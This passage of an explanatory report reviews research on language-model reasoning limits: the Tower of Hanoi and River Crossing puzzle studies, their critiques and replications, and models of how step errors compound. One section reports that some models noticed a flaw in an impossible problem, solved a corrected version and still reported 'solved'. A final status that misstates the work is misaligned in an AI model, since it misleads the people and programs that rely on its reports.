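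The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but near the size where they began to fail they wrote less, with most of their token budget unused. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smallest for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that extra reasoning can help only up to a certain difficulty. They also found that on easy puzzles, Claude's chains of thought often reached a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the correct solution came late, and on the largest there was none.

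The simulator also recorded Claude's first wrong move. In the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves, it typically came around move 100, and in the eight-disk version around move 40 or 50. Claude sometimes went wrong earlier on a longer puzzle, making more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. It almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and went wrong by about move 4. Solution length alone therefore can't explain which puzzles Claude fails. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web, but they did not measure this.

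In a further experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt. Following a procedure should take less work than finding one, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They took this as a sign that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as discovering them.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, sees the failures reported in the paper as the latest evidence that neural networks do badly on problems unlike their training examples. He notes in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that conventional programs solved the Tower of Hanoi around 1957. The puzzle does not need much intelligence. A patient person can solve it by moving the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only other legal move in between.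 A system that can't keep this up for 255 moves clearly has some weakness, but the paper's critics disputed whether that weakness was in reasoning.

### A rebuttal that began as a joke

The best-known criticism came from Alex Lawsen, who worked at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blamed the collapse mainly on the design of the experiments. Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, did most of the writing and was originally listed as first author. RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* at first attributed the comment to Anthropic and later added a correction.

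Lawsen then explained that the comment was a joke, meant as "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Lawsen realised this had gone wrong when a researcher said that conferences regularly receive serious submissions of about the same quality. The technology site The Decoder summed up the comment as a joke filled with errors, and Marcus dismissed it on the same grounds. But a joke can still contain a correct argument. Kellogg noted at the time that one of Apple's puzzles really was impossible, and Lawsen's revised version corrects several mistakes while keeping the main objections.

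### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

The Apple team used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with such a boat. The simulator therefore counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure, even if a model correctly said they had no solution.

A short argument shows why six pairs can't cross. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent, because otherwise they would be with someone else's. So as long as the agents stay divided, each crossing has to carry whole pairs, and a boat for three holds only one pair. The first crossing that divides the agents takes at most three of them, leaving at least three behind. Unless the return trip brings all the agents together again at the start, it carries one pair, so at least four pairs are now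 on the starting bank. The next crossing can't take all four agents, so it can take only one pair. After that, one pair crosses and one pair returns forever. With five pairs, the same steps can leave just three agents beside the boat, and those three can cross together.

The fault would have been easy to detect. With six pairs, there are only 2¹³ = 8,192 ways to place the people and the boat on the two banks, so a program could search them all in a moment. Running a solver on every instance, as BeyondBench does, would have caught the fault before any model was tested on the puzzle.

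In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues keep only the puzzles with two to five pairs. They write that larger puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the problem and makes it less suitable for testing planning, but they don't describe the original choice as a mistake. They say their main finding still holds because most models already failed at three pairs. Those failures were real, since three pairs can cross in a boat for two. But only four sizes remain, and the two-pair puzzle tests little, because the prompt includes its complete solution as an example of the answer format.

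### Answers too long to write

Lawsen's other main objection was that the Tower of Hanoi requires very long answers. At about ten tokens per move, a twelve-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens. A thirteen-disk solution takes roughly 82,000, which is more than the models could write, so a model was certain to fail any test with thirteen or more disks, even if it had the right method. The revised paper leaves out those sizes.

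The token limit can't explain why the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, because an eight-disk solution takes about 2,600 tokens, or 4 percent of the budget. The first version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain the failures because it put the limit at about seven disks. It wrongly assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step of their reasoning, which would make the token count grow with the square of the number of moves. It also gave a figure of five tokens per move, while its formulas used ten. Lawsen corrected both errors and conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit.

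In the revised comment, Lawsen argues instead that models choose to stop early, citing someone else's rerun of the experiment in which a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. Such an answer doesn't show that the model has lost track of the solution, and a grader should record it separately from an illegal move. But many of the failures in Apple's data look different, since a wrong move around move 40 is not an abbreviation. Shojaee and colleagues also discarded answers that didn't follow the requested format, which probably removed some of the shortened lists. The drop in reasoning tokens is harder to interpret, because a model will write less whether it abandons a long list or settles early on a wrong solution.

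To test whether models knew the method without making them write out all 32,767 moves, Lawsen asked several of them for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others nearly always got the program right in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable figures. The result shows that the models could produce the algorithm, which Shojaee and colleagues had never denied. They think it likely that the models saw such programs in training, and they wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself. Lawrence Chan, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model without the code interpreter that ordinary chatbots have. His objection is to the choice of test and doesn't dispute the result.

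Lawsen found a smaller fault in Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, but the simulator accepted any legal one. Finding the shortest solution is a hard computational problem in general, though a program can quickly find one that is close to the shortest. A model that took the instruction literally may have worked on a harder problem than the one being graded. The prompt printed in Apple's revised paper doesn't ask for the shortest solution.

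### Apple's further experiments

Other critics blamed random sampling, since a long answer gives a model many chances to draw a wrong token. The Apple team responded by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes that randomness. The model failed completely at eight disks, whereas with sampling it had solved 18 percent of the eight-disk puzzles and failed completely only at nine. The difference was much larger in Blocks World. R1 failed completely at four blocks without sampling, but with sampling it solved 44 percent of the four-block puzzles and did not fail completely until 30 blocks.

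These results make unlucky sampling an unlikely cause of the collapse, but they don't rule out an accumulation of small errors, because the highest-scoring token can also be wrong. DeepSeek advises running R1 at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to avoid endless repetition and incoherent text. Apple used zero and one, which may explain part of the poor performance at temperature zero.

Critics had also objected that giving the models the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt told them nothing new, because they had probably memorised it. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and again found no improvement.

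But the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping is a search. It tries the possible moves in turn and backs out of those that lead to a dead end, so a model that follows it still has to find the solution. The one for the Tower of Hanoi does determine every move, but it is recursive: to move n disks, it moves n − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. Anyone following it by hand has to remember all the unfinished stages. Moving the smallest disk on every other turn requires no such memory and would have been a better test. The experiment shows that these two procedures didn't help, which is much weaker than showing that the models can't follow an algorithm.

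### A replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro

Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council repeated two of the puzzles with a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They split the Tower of Hanoi into stages so that the model did not have to write long answers. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves, and the next prompt started from the position the model had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks upward.

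This is good evidence that output limits were not the main problem, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it doesn't show that the model was unable to plan. The eight-disk puzzle takes at least 255 correct moves however many prompts they are spread over, so small errors have just as many chances to occur. Working in stages may even make the puzzle harder, because at each new prompt the model has to work out what to do next from the position alone.

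Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also let two copies of the model take turns. The results were worse, with problems starting at four disks. In most trials the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, so a simulator that checked only for rule violations would have missed the failure.

The results were very different on River Crossing, where they used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 crossings. It also had little trouble with a boat for two. Puzzles with that boat are solvable only for three pairs or fewer, so the easy cases apparently included the three-pair puzzle that Shojaee and colleagues rely on in their reply.

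The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the solution takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeating this until everyone is over. The hardest puzzles were much smaller, with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of valid solutions, and the argument about divided agents supports this explanation. With five pairs, three agents have to cross together, one of them has to come back with that agent's actor, and the last three agents have to cross next. No other way of dividing the agents leads to a solution.

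The paper's discussion wrongly says that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three are easier because they have more solutions. By the rule stated earlier in the paper, those puzzles have no solutions. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, which left such puzzles out, but it shows how easily a puzzle's stated size can mislead even people looking for this fault.

### Nine puzzles in 2026

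*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles. They kept the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing and added Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, graph colouring, measuring water with two jugs, finding values that make a logical formula true, and sums in which letters stand for digits. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and the Apple study's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at five or six levels of difficulty.

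Accuracy still fell as the puzzles got harder, most steeply between the third and fourth levels. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80 percent of its answers correct, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with over 70 percent. But the order of the models changed from puzzle to puzzle:

| Puzzle | Result |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Every model solved levels 1 and 2; only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4 |
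| River Crossing | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable throughout; the others often failed from level 2 |
| Checker Jumping | Several models failed from level 2; GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
| Logical formulas | Most models failed from level 3; GPT-5 Pro solved every level up to 6 |
| Rubik's Cube | Every model solved levels 1 to 3; only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
| Sudoku | Almost every attempt failed; only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro solved level 1 |

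The best model overall failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, while DeepSeek V3.2, which often failed on other puzzles, went furthest on Rubik's Cube. If the models shared one general limit on reasoning, roughly the same ones would probably fail first on every puzzle. Differences in training, or in how well each model handles a particular answer format, could produce these uneven results.

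Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually. That is a doubtful test for the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a small, steady error rate per move would produce a sudden drop. The prompt format may also cause some of the failures. The Sudoku prompt presents the grid as an unbroken string of 81 characters, so the model has to work out which characters share a column or a block. But BeyondBench also found very low accuracy on nine-by-nine Sudoku, so the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

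The study has a fault of its own in Checker Jumping. A checker may jump only over one of the opposite colour, but the marking program tests only whether the square in between is occupied, so it can accept an illegal solution. This error can only make models look better than they are, whereas Apple's impossible puzzles made them look worse.

### How newer models respond to impossible problems

Lawsen wrote that Apple's simulator had penalised models for recognising the unsolvable puzzles, but gave no examples of a model recognising one. A proper test would offer "cannot solve" as an answer and include a solvable version of every problem, since otherwise a model could get full marks by rejecting everything.

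*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, October 2026) describes such a test, made up of 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one version is sound and the other contains a value or assumption that makes it physically impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down, and a gauge measures how far its left end moves. The rest of the data imply that this end rises by 3.49 millimetres. The gauge reading agrees in the sound version, but in the impossible version it shows that the end has moved down by 2.84 millimetres. Each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn that anything might be wrong.

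The 14 models varied widely in how many of the 30 impossible problems they rejected. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Sonnet 5 only 3. Among models in the middle of the field, skill at solving such problems was a poor predictor of how many impossible ones they rejected. On a separate set of 25 sound problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible ones. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems but also 14 of the solvable versions, so the first figure alone would have wrongly suggested moderate success. Each time, the only reason it gave was the difficulty of calculating by hand.

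Models sometimes noticed the flaw in a problem but still failed to reject it. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version of the problem and then reported "solved". A person reading the reply would learn about the flaw, but a program that reads only the final status would miss it. Yang and Wang used AI raters to identify these cases and checked the numbers in the answers separately.

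The wording of the options also affected the results. Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked them to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the solvable ones. A designer who adds an option for impossible problems therefore has to check how it affects performance on solvable ones.

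These results make it plausible that a recent model would reject the six-pair River Crossing puzzle, but they don't establish it. In the mechanics problems, a correct calculation contradicts something in the problem statement. Nothing in the River Crossing prompt looks wrong, and a model can discover that the puzzle is impossible only through a proof or an exhaustive search.

### Which claims of 2025 still stand

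The narrow claim about the Tower of Hanoi has held up well. Without tools, the reasoning models of 2025 usually failed at around eight disks, long before they ran out of tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed there even when it never had to write a long answer. The claim about River Crossing does not hold for reasoning models in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve small River Crossing puzzles in 2025, and by 2026 GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were reliable at every level that Utsho and colleagues tested.

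The claim that reasoning models can't develop a general ability to solve problems was never well supported. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning. Another reason for caution, given in the forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, is that larger models have overcome many of the weaknesses that earlier critics described. Lawsen was right that some puzzles were impossible and that some answers were too long for the models' output limit. But neither fault explains the failures at eight disks, where a model that can write a correct program for the puzzle still makes a mistake within its first hundred moves.

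## The view that small errors add up over many steps

A system that makes one mistake in every hundred steps will usually finish a ten-step task and usually fail a 200-step one. On this view, the reasoning models that failed the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi had the right method but made an error while carrying it out. A more accurate model would also fail, but on a longer puzzle. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same arithmetic to argue that language models are doomed on long outputs because they will eventually get a token wrong. Others find the arithmetic encouraging because it implies that a small gain in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible.

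### From step accuracy to horizon length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. It then gets two steps right with probability p × p and n steps right with probability pⁿ. The horizon length H is the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls below a set level s, usually one half. Setting pᴴ equal to s and taking logarithms gives

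H = ln s / ln p.

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, it is about 693.

| Step accuracy | Steps at a 50% chance | Steps at an 80% chance | Steps at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, the horizon length at one half is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. The table also shows that the horizon depends heavily on how much reliability a user needs. A model with a horizon of 693 steps at one half can do only ten steps if the chance of failure has to stay under 1 percent.

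### Testing execution alone

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that the Apple puzzles mix up planning (deciding what steps to take) with execution (carrying them out). They designed a task that requires only execution, because the model is given both the plan (which words to add) and the knowledge it needs (the words' values). The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57.

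The study uses three measures of accuracy. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates the total correctly at a given step, even if it started from a wrong total. Turn accuracy is the same measure applied to a whole turn, which can contain several steps. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. If a model writes 58 instead of 57 and then correctly adds −64 to get −6, the second step counts as correct for step accuracy, but the run already counts as failed for task accuracy.

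In the first experiment, Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models received one word per turn and had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but the task accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. Under the simple formula, a horizon of 15 corresponds to a step accuracy of 95.5 percent. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task needs no knowledge that a larger model might have stored.

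The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or add two of them. They did somewhat worse when they kept a running total of numbers given directly, and worst when they had to do everything at once. Sinha and colleagues count badly formatted answers as errors and call their rate, about one in ten, low. But if spread evenly over the turns, these errors alone would give a horizon of only seven turns, so formatting may explain a good part of the short horizons.

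Models could add up much longer lists when they reasoned in writing. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tried, including the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, could handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. The last column below gives the error rate per step that would produce each result if that rate were constant.

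| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied step error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

At a level of one half, these lengths would roughly triple. The lengths overstate how many steps the models can do in sequence, because numbers can be added in any order and a model can add them in groups. To check this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the numbers with small matrices, which have to be multiplied in order. Models without written reasoning couldn't multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again helped a great deal.

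The error rate per step on one task also does not carry over to other tasks. At one error in 540 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro would complete 255 steps without an error 62 percent of the time, yet it consistently failed the Tower of Hanoi at that length.

### How a model's own errors affect later steps

In the running-total task, models' step accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 100 instead of staying constant. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. Models may get worse because the text they are working from gets longer, or because it contains their own mistakes.

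To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with an invented history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. When the history was entirely correct, any decline in accuracy by turn 100 had to come from length. The smaller models became less accurate, but three models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell in all the models, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

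Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, however, were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. This may be because their training rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. It may also be because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. Models without reasoning did better when shown only the most recent turns. Telling them to check earlier answers gave mixed results and used a lot of text.

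An error can also spread without making new errors more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed a series of records without written reasoning and numbered each one. At about step 100, Serval changed the number in the model's last answer to one ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. By the definition above, its step accuracy after that point was perfect, but every later number was wrong. When Serval put the correct number in front of each new record, the model returned to the right count within two steps.

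Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs by AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task through many actions. They judged that between 20 and 48 percent of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because whether a step was correct in such tasks is often a matter of opinion.

### Steps that are not equally hard

The formula also assumes that every step is equally difficult. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* by fitting pⁿ to the results of five non-reasoning models on three tasks with 5 to 50 steps. They report that a constant step accuracy explains over 90 percent of the variation on two of the tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fit is good when the model has to track the values of seven variables. The fitted step accuracy of 0.987 predicts 52 percent success at 50 steps,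 and Claude achieved 55 percent.

The fit is much worse on a task that involves rearranging a three-by-three grid, although Chapra and colleagues count it as a success too. The fitted value of 0.929 predicts 48 percent accuracy at ten steps and 2.5 percent at 50, while Claude scored 25 and 10 percent. Accuracy that drops quickly and then levels off suggests that some instances were much easier than others. On the third task, which involves alliances and rivalries among ten characters, Claude's horizon was under five steps, compared with 53 on the variables task.

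Difficulty can vary within a single instance as well. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the solution strategy for two of the Apple puzzles and then asked for each move in a separate prompt that showed only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini never exceeded 8 percent on any move. On Checker Jumping it made almost no errors on most moves, but once there were 12 checkers of each colour, it failed more than half the time on a few moves. A single move with a 50 percent error rate reduces the chance of a perfect run as much as 69 moves with a 1 percent error rate. The length of the run didn't cause these failures, because the prompts contained no history. The failures also recurred so consistently that voting among repeated attempts often didn't help.

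Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make a related objection to LeCun's argument. They propose that a text of n tokens contains only k important ones, with a high error rate, and that errors on the rest are rare:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If k grows much more slowly than n, long texts are far more reliable than LeCun's arithmetic suggests. Arbuzov and colleagues base this argument on other people's findings and did not measure the quantities together. The argument is plausible for essays, which can still be good with a clumsy phrase in them. It is weaker for the tasks in this report, because a running total or a Tower of Hanoi solution needs every step to be right, so k grows in proportion to the number of steps.

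### The rival account: step error grows with depth

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the error rate itself rises during a run, for reasons built into the models. They write the error at step d as

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L,

where ε₀ is the error rate at the start and γ sets how fast it grows. L is the number of steps over which the model can still make out the current state clearly. They attribute the growth to attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier tokens. As the text gets longer, they argue, attention spreads over more of it and picks out the current state less sharply.

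The chance of an error-free run of m steps is the product of 1 − ε(1), 1 − ε(2) and so on up to 1 − ε(m). Since 1 − x is never larger than e⁻ˣ, this product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the errors. Adding up the errors gives

P(no error in m steps) ≤ exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L)).

For GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, Guo and colleagues estimate that ε₀ is 0.02 and γ/L is 0.001. At 22 steps, the first term is 22 × 0.02 = 0.44 and the second is 0.001 × 22 × 23/2 = 0.253. They sum to 0.693, and exp(−0.693) is one half. If the error had stayed at 0.02 per step, the value would have fallen to one half only at about 35 steps.

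The two accounts differ more in what better models can achieve than in their starting horizons of 22 and 35 steps. Suppose developers cut the starting error to a tenth, from 0.02 to 0.002. With a constant error rate, the horizon grows from 35 steps to about 350. With the growth term unchanged, it grows from 22 to about 35. Even a starting error of zero would extend it only to 37, which is why Guo and colleagues speak of a ceiling.

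### Written reasoning compared with a solver

Their main task is to turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. The depth of an instance is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and ranges from 1 to 60. They tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 in several conditions, in which the models reasoned in writing, did so after being told the exact number of swaps needed, or could call a program that solves the puzzle. The table shows seven of the models. The percentages are for instances that need more than 20 swaps, and the last column gives the depth at which accuracy with written reasoning crosses 50%.

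| Model | Written reasoning | Told the number of swaps | With solver | Depth at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 21% | 76% | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 22% | 78% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 34% | 90% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 41% | 94% | 27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25% | 30% | 85% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 46% | 93% | 29 |
| o3-mini | 42% | 48% | 94% | 31 |

The twelve models scored 17 to 42 percent with written reasoning and 76 to 94 percent with the solver. Encouraging the models to reason for longer added about one percentage point. From the shallowest instances to the deepest, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88 to 7 percent with written reasoning and from 94 to 82 percent with the solver.

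These results are a strong practical reason to give models a solver when an exact one exists, but they explain little about why models fail without one. The solver returns the whole sequence of swaps after a single call, so the model only has to make the call and copy the result. Most of the remaining failures were formatting or copying mistakes. Models with the solver also did better at every depth, including the shallowest, so the depth at 50 percent isn't where tools start to help.

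The last column is also hard to reconcile with the first. Llama-3.3-70B supposedly stays above one half up to 28 swaps and GPT-4o only up to 22, yet Llama scored lower on instances with more than 20 swaps. For both results to be right, Llama's accuracy would have to drop from one half to an average of around 11 percent soon after 28 swaps, a much sharper fall than GPT-4o's. This matters because Guo and colleagues use the figure of 28 to argue that the horizon grows with the square root of a model's internal width. They concede that the trend is based on four models and that the total number of parameters predicts it equally well.

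### Is the ceiling built into the models?

Guo and colleagues' main evidence for a built-in limit comes from training Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,000 correct solutions of the shortest possible length. They reasoned that if the model had lacked only good examples, its accuracy should have risen by at least five percentage points. It rose by 6.2 points on instances with up to ten swaps, but by only 0.4 points on those with 31 to 40 swaps and 0.2 points on those with more than 40. The average gain above 20 swaps was 0.9 points.

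The eight-billion-parameter model barely improved after training on 5,000 examples, which is consistent with a ceiling. But it was one of the smallest models in the study, and a larger one trained on five million examples might improve more. Guo and colleagues say that larger experiments are needed. They also chose the five-point threshold themselves.

They also acknowledge that the data determine only the ratio γ/L, and that they assumed the separate values, 0.15 and 150. This doesn't affect the calculation of 22 steps, which uses only the ratio, but nobody measured the 150 steps over which attention supposedly stays sharp. They did measure the entropy of attention, which is how evenly it is spread, in several open models. They report that the growth in entropy accounts for about 11 percent of the rise in step error that their formula requires. They attribute the other 89 percent to a decline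 in attention to the most relevant tokens, which they did not measure separately.

The rise in error might be due to longer lists rather than to depth itself. Eight items never need more than 28 swaps, so the deeper instances all have 12 or 16 items. Longer lists are probably harder to track from the first step onward, which would make accuracy fall faster with depth even if the error rate within each run were constant. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that depth and size vary together here and point to other tasks where the size is fixed. On those tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy falls below one half at similar depths, between 19 and 24 steps. But a single crossing point is not enough to tell whether the error rate was rising, because a constant rate of 3.3 percent per step would also give a horizon of 21 steps.

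Results on other tasks are hard to reconcile with a general ceiling at about 30 steps. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy falls below one half at 29 swaps here, but in Sinha and colleagues' tests it added up lists of more than 100 numbers. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a message into a fixed-length code. The model had to make 196 tool calls in order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. With one provider, it got the right code in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one. Another 71 runs ended without a code, including some abandoned development runs. Even 21 out of 105 is far more than GPT-4o's estimated error rates would predict, since they give less than a one in ten billion chance of completing 196 steps without an error. The comparison favors gpt-oss-120b, because the tools did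 the arithmetic and the model only had to pass the numbers along.

Pai and Xian also found that success collapsed when the model's earlier reasoning was not kept in its context. When they moved the same text into the model's visible messages, the model usually failed within the first 24 calls. Its weights were the same each time, so its architecture can't explain the difference.

### Measuring step error after a correct history

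If errors merely add up, a model that has made no mistakes in 100 steps should be as likely to get the next step right as it was the first, but if attention degrades with depth, it should be less likely. To tell these two accounts apart, testers have to measure the error rate at each step using only runs with no earlier mistakes.

Guo and colleagues estimated their error rates from the curve of final accuracy against depth, and they acknowledge that these may differ from the rates their bound requires. They also measured the error rate after one correct step, averaged over all depths. It was 3.1 percent, compared with 8.9 percent after an incorrect step. A constant error rate of 3.1 percent gives a horizon of 22 steps, the same as their formula with a growing error rate. The constant rate fits the deepest instances less well than the formula, because it predicts 21 percent accuracy at 50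 steps and GPT-4o scored below 10 percent beyond that depth. However, those instances also have the longest lists, which could be another reason for the low scores.

Curves of success against task length can also mislead in the other direction. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a person would need for the task. Ord revised this view in 2026 because newer analyses suggested that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against length can't support this conclusion, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 1 percent per step and the other half 10 percent. The average error rate on the first step is 5.5 percent. After 50 steps, almost all the runs on hard tasks have failed,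 so the average among the surviving runs is about 1.1 percent, although no task became easier.

Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once and measure pass^2, the probability that two runs of the same task both succeed. The further pass^2 lies above the square of the single-run success rate, the more tasks of the same length must differ in difficulty. In one release of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, this method suggested a rising error rate for five leading models. In the next release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

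Fully specified tasks allow a more direct measurement, because a program can check every step. Sinha and colleagues came close to the ideal test by using corrected histories. After 100 turns without an error, the smaller models had become less accurate and the three largest had not. Pushkin and Abbé saw a similar contrast over only eight moves. When the first move was right, o4-mini typically got worse over the following moves, while the newer GPT-5.2 stayed accurate.

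Serval's experiment suggests that the kind of step also matters. Over 400 steps, Qwen3-8B made no counting errors in 8,000 attempts. Its error rate on copying a code and adding two numbers stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 percent, with no clear rise. But when it had to recognise records it had seen before, the error rate among runs with no earlier recognition error rose from 0.2 percent in the first 200 steps to 1.1 percent in the last 200. In most of the late errors, the model failed to recognise records from 150 or more steps earlier or mistook new records for old ones. It was no worse at recognising records from 5 or 40 steps earlier than it had been at the start. Errors therefore rose where the model had more to remember, and the number of steps alone had little visible effect.

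## The view that models lose track beyond a fixed amount

Some researchers think a model can keep track of only a fixed amount at once, so its answers go from almost always right to mostly wrong when a task exceeds that amount. If small errors added up instead, accuracy would decline gradually from the first step. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) looked for such a limit by asking 205 language models to count.

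They ask the model, for example, how many times "a" occurs in "a, a, a, a, a", and tell it to reply with a single whole number. The model can't skip any item, because each one changes the total, and it can't look the answer up, because no item records the total. A person counting on paper can put a pencil mark beside the 40th letter and carry on from there. A model can write "40 so far", but the note doesn't help it find its place again, because the 40th "a" looks the same as the 41st. Dai and Fan call the ability to keep such a running summary "task modeling" and hypothesize that counting is its simplest case.

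### Locating the boundary

Each test starts with one item and adds one at a time, with a single attempt per length and no tools. The result is a row of right and wrong answers. Counting capacity is the length beyond which the model no longer gives the exact count more often than not. To find it, Dai and Fan assume that accuracy has one rate, p₁, up to some length and another, p₂, after it, with p₁ above one half and p₂ below. Suppose a cut leaves n₁ answers before it, of which c₁ are right, and n₂ after it, of which c₂ are right. The best estimates of the two rates are c₁/n₁ and c₂/n₂, and the log-likelihood of the record is

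ℓ = c₁ ln p₁ + (n₁ − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n₂ − c₂) ln(1 − p₂).
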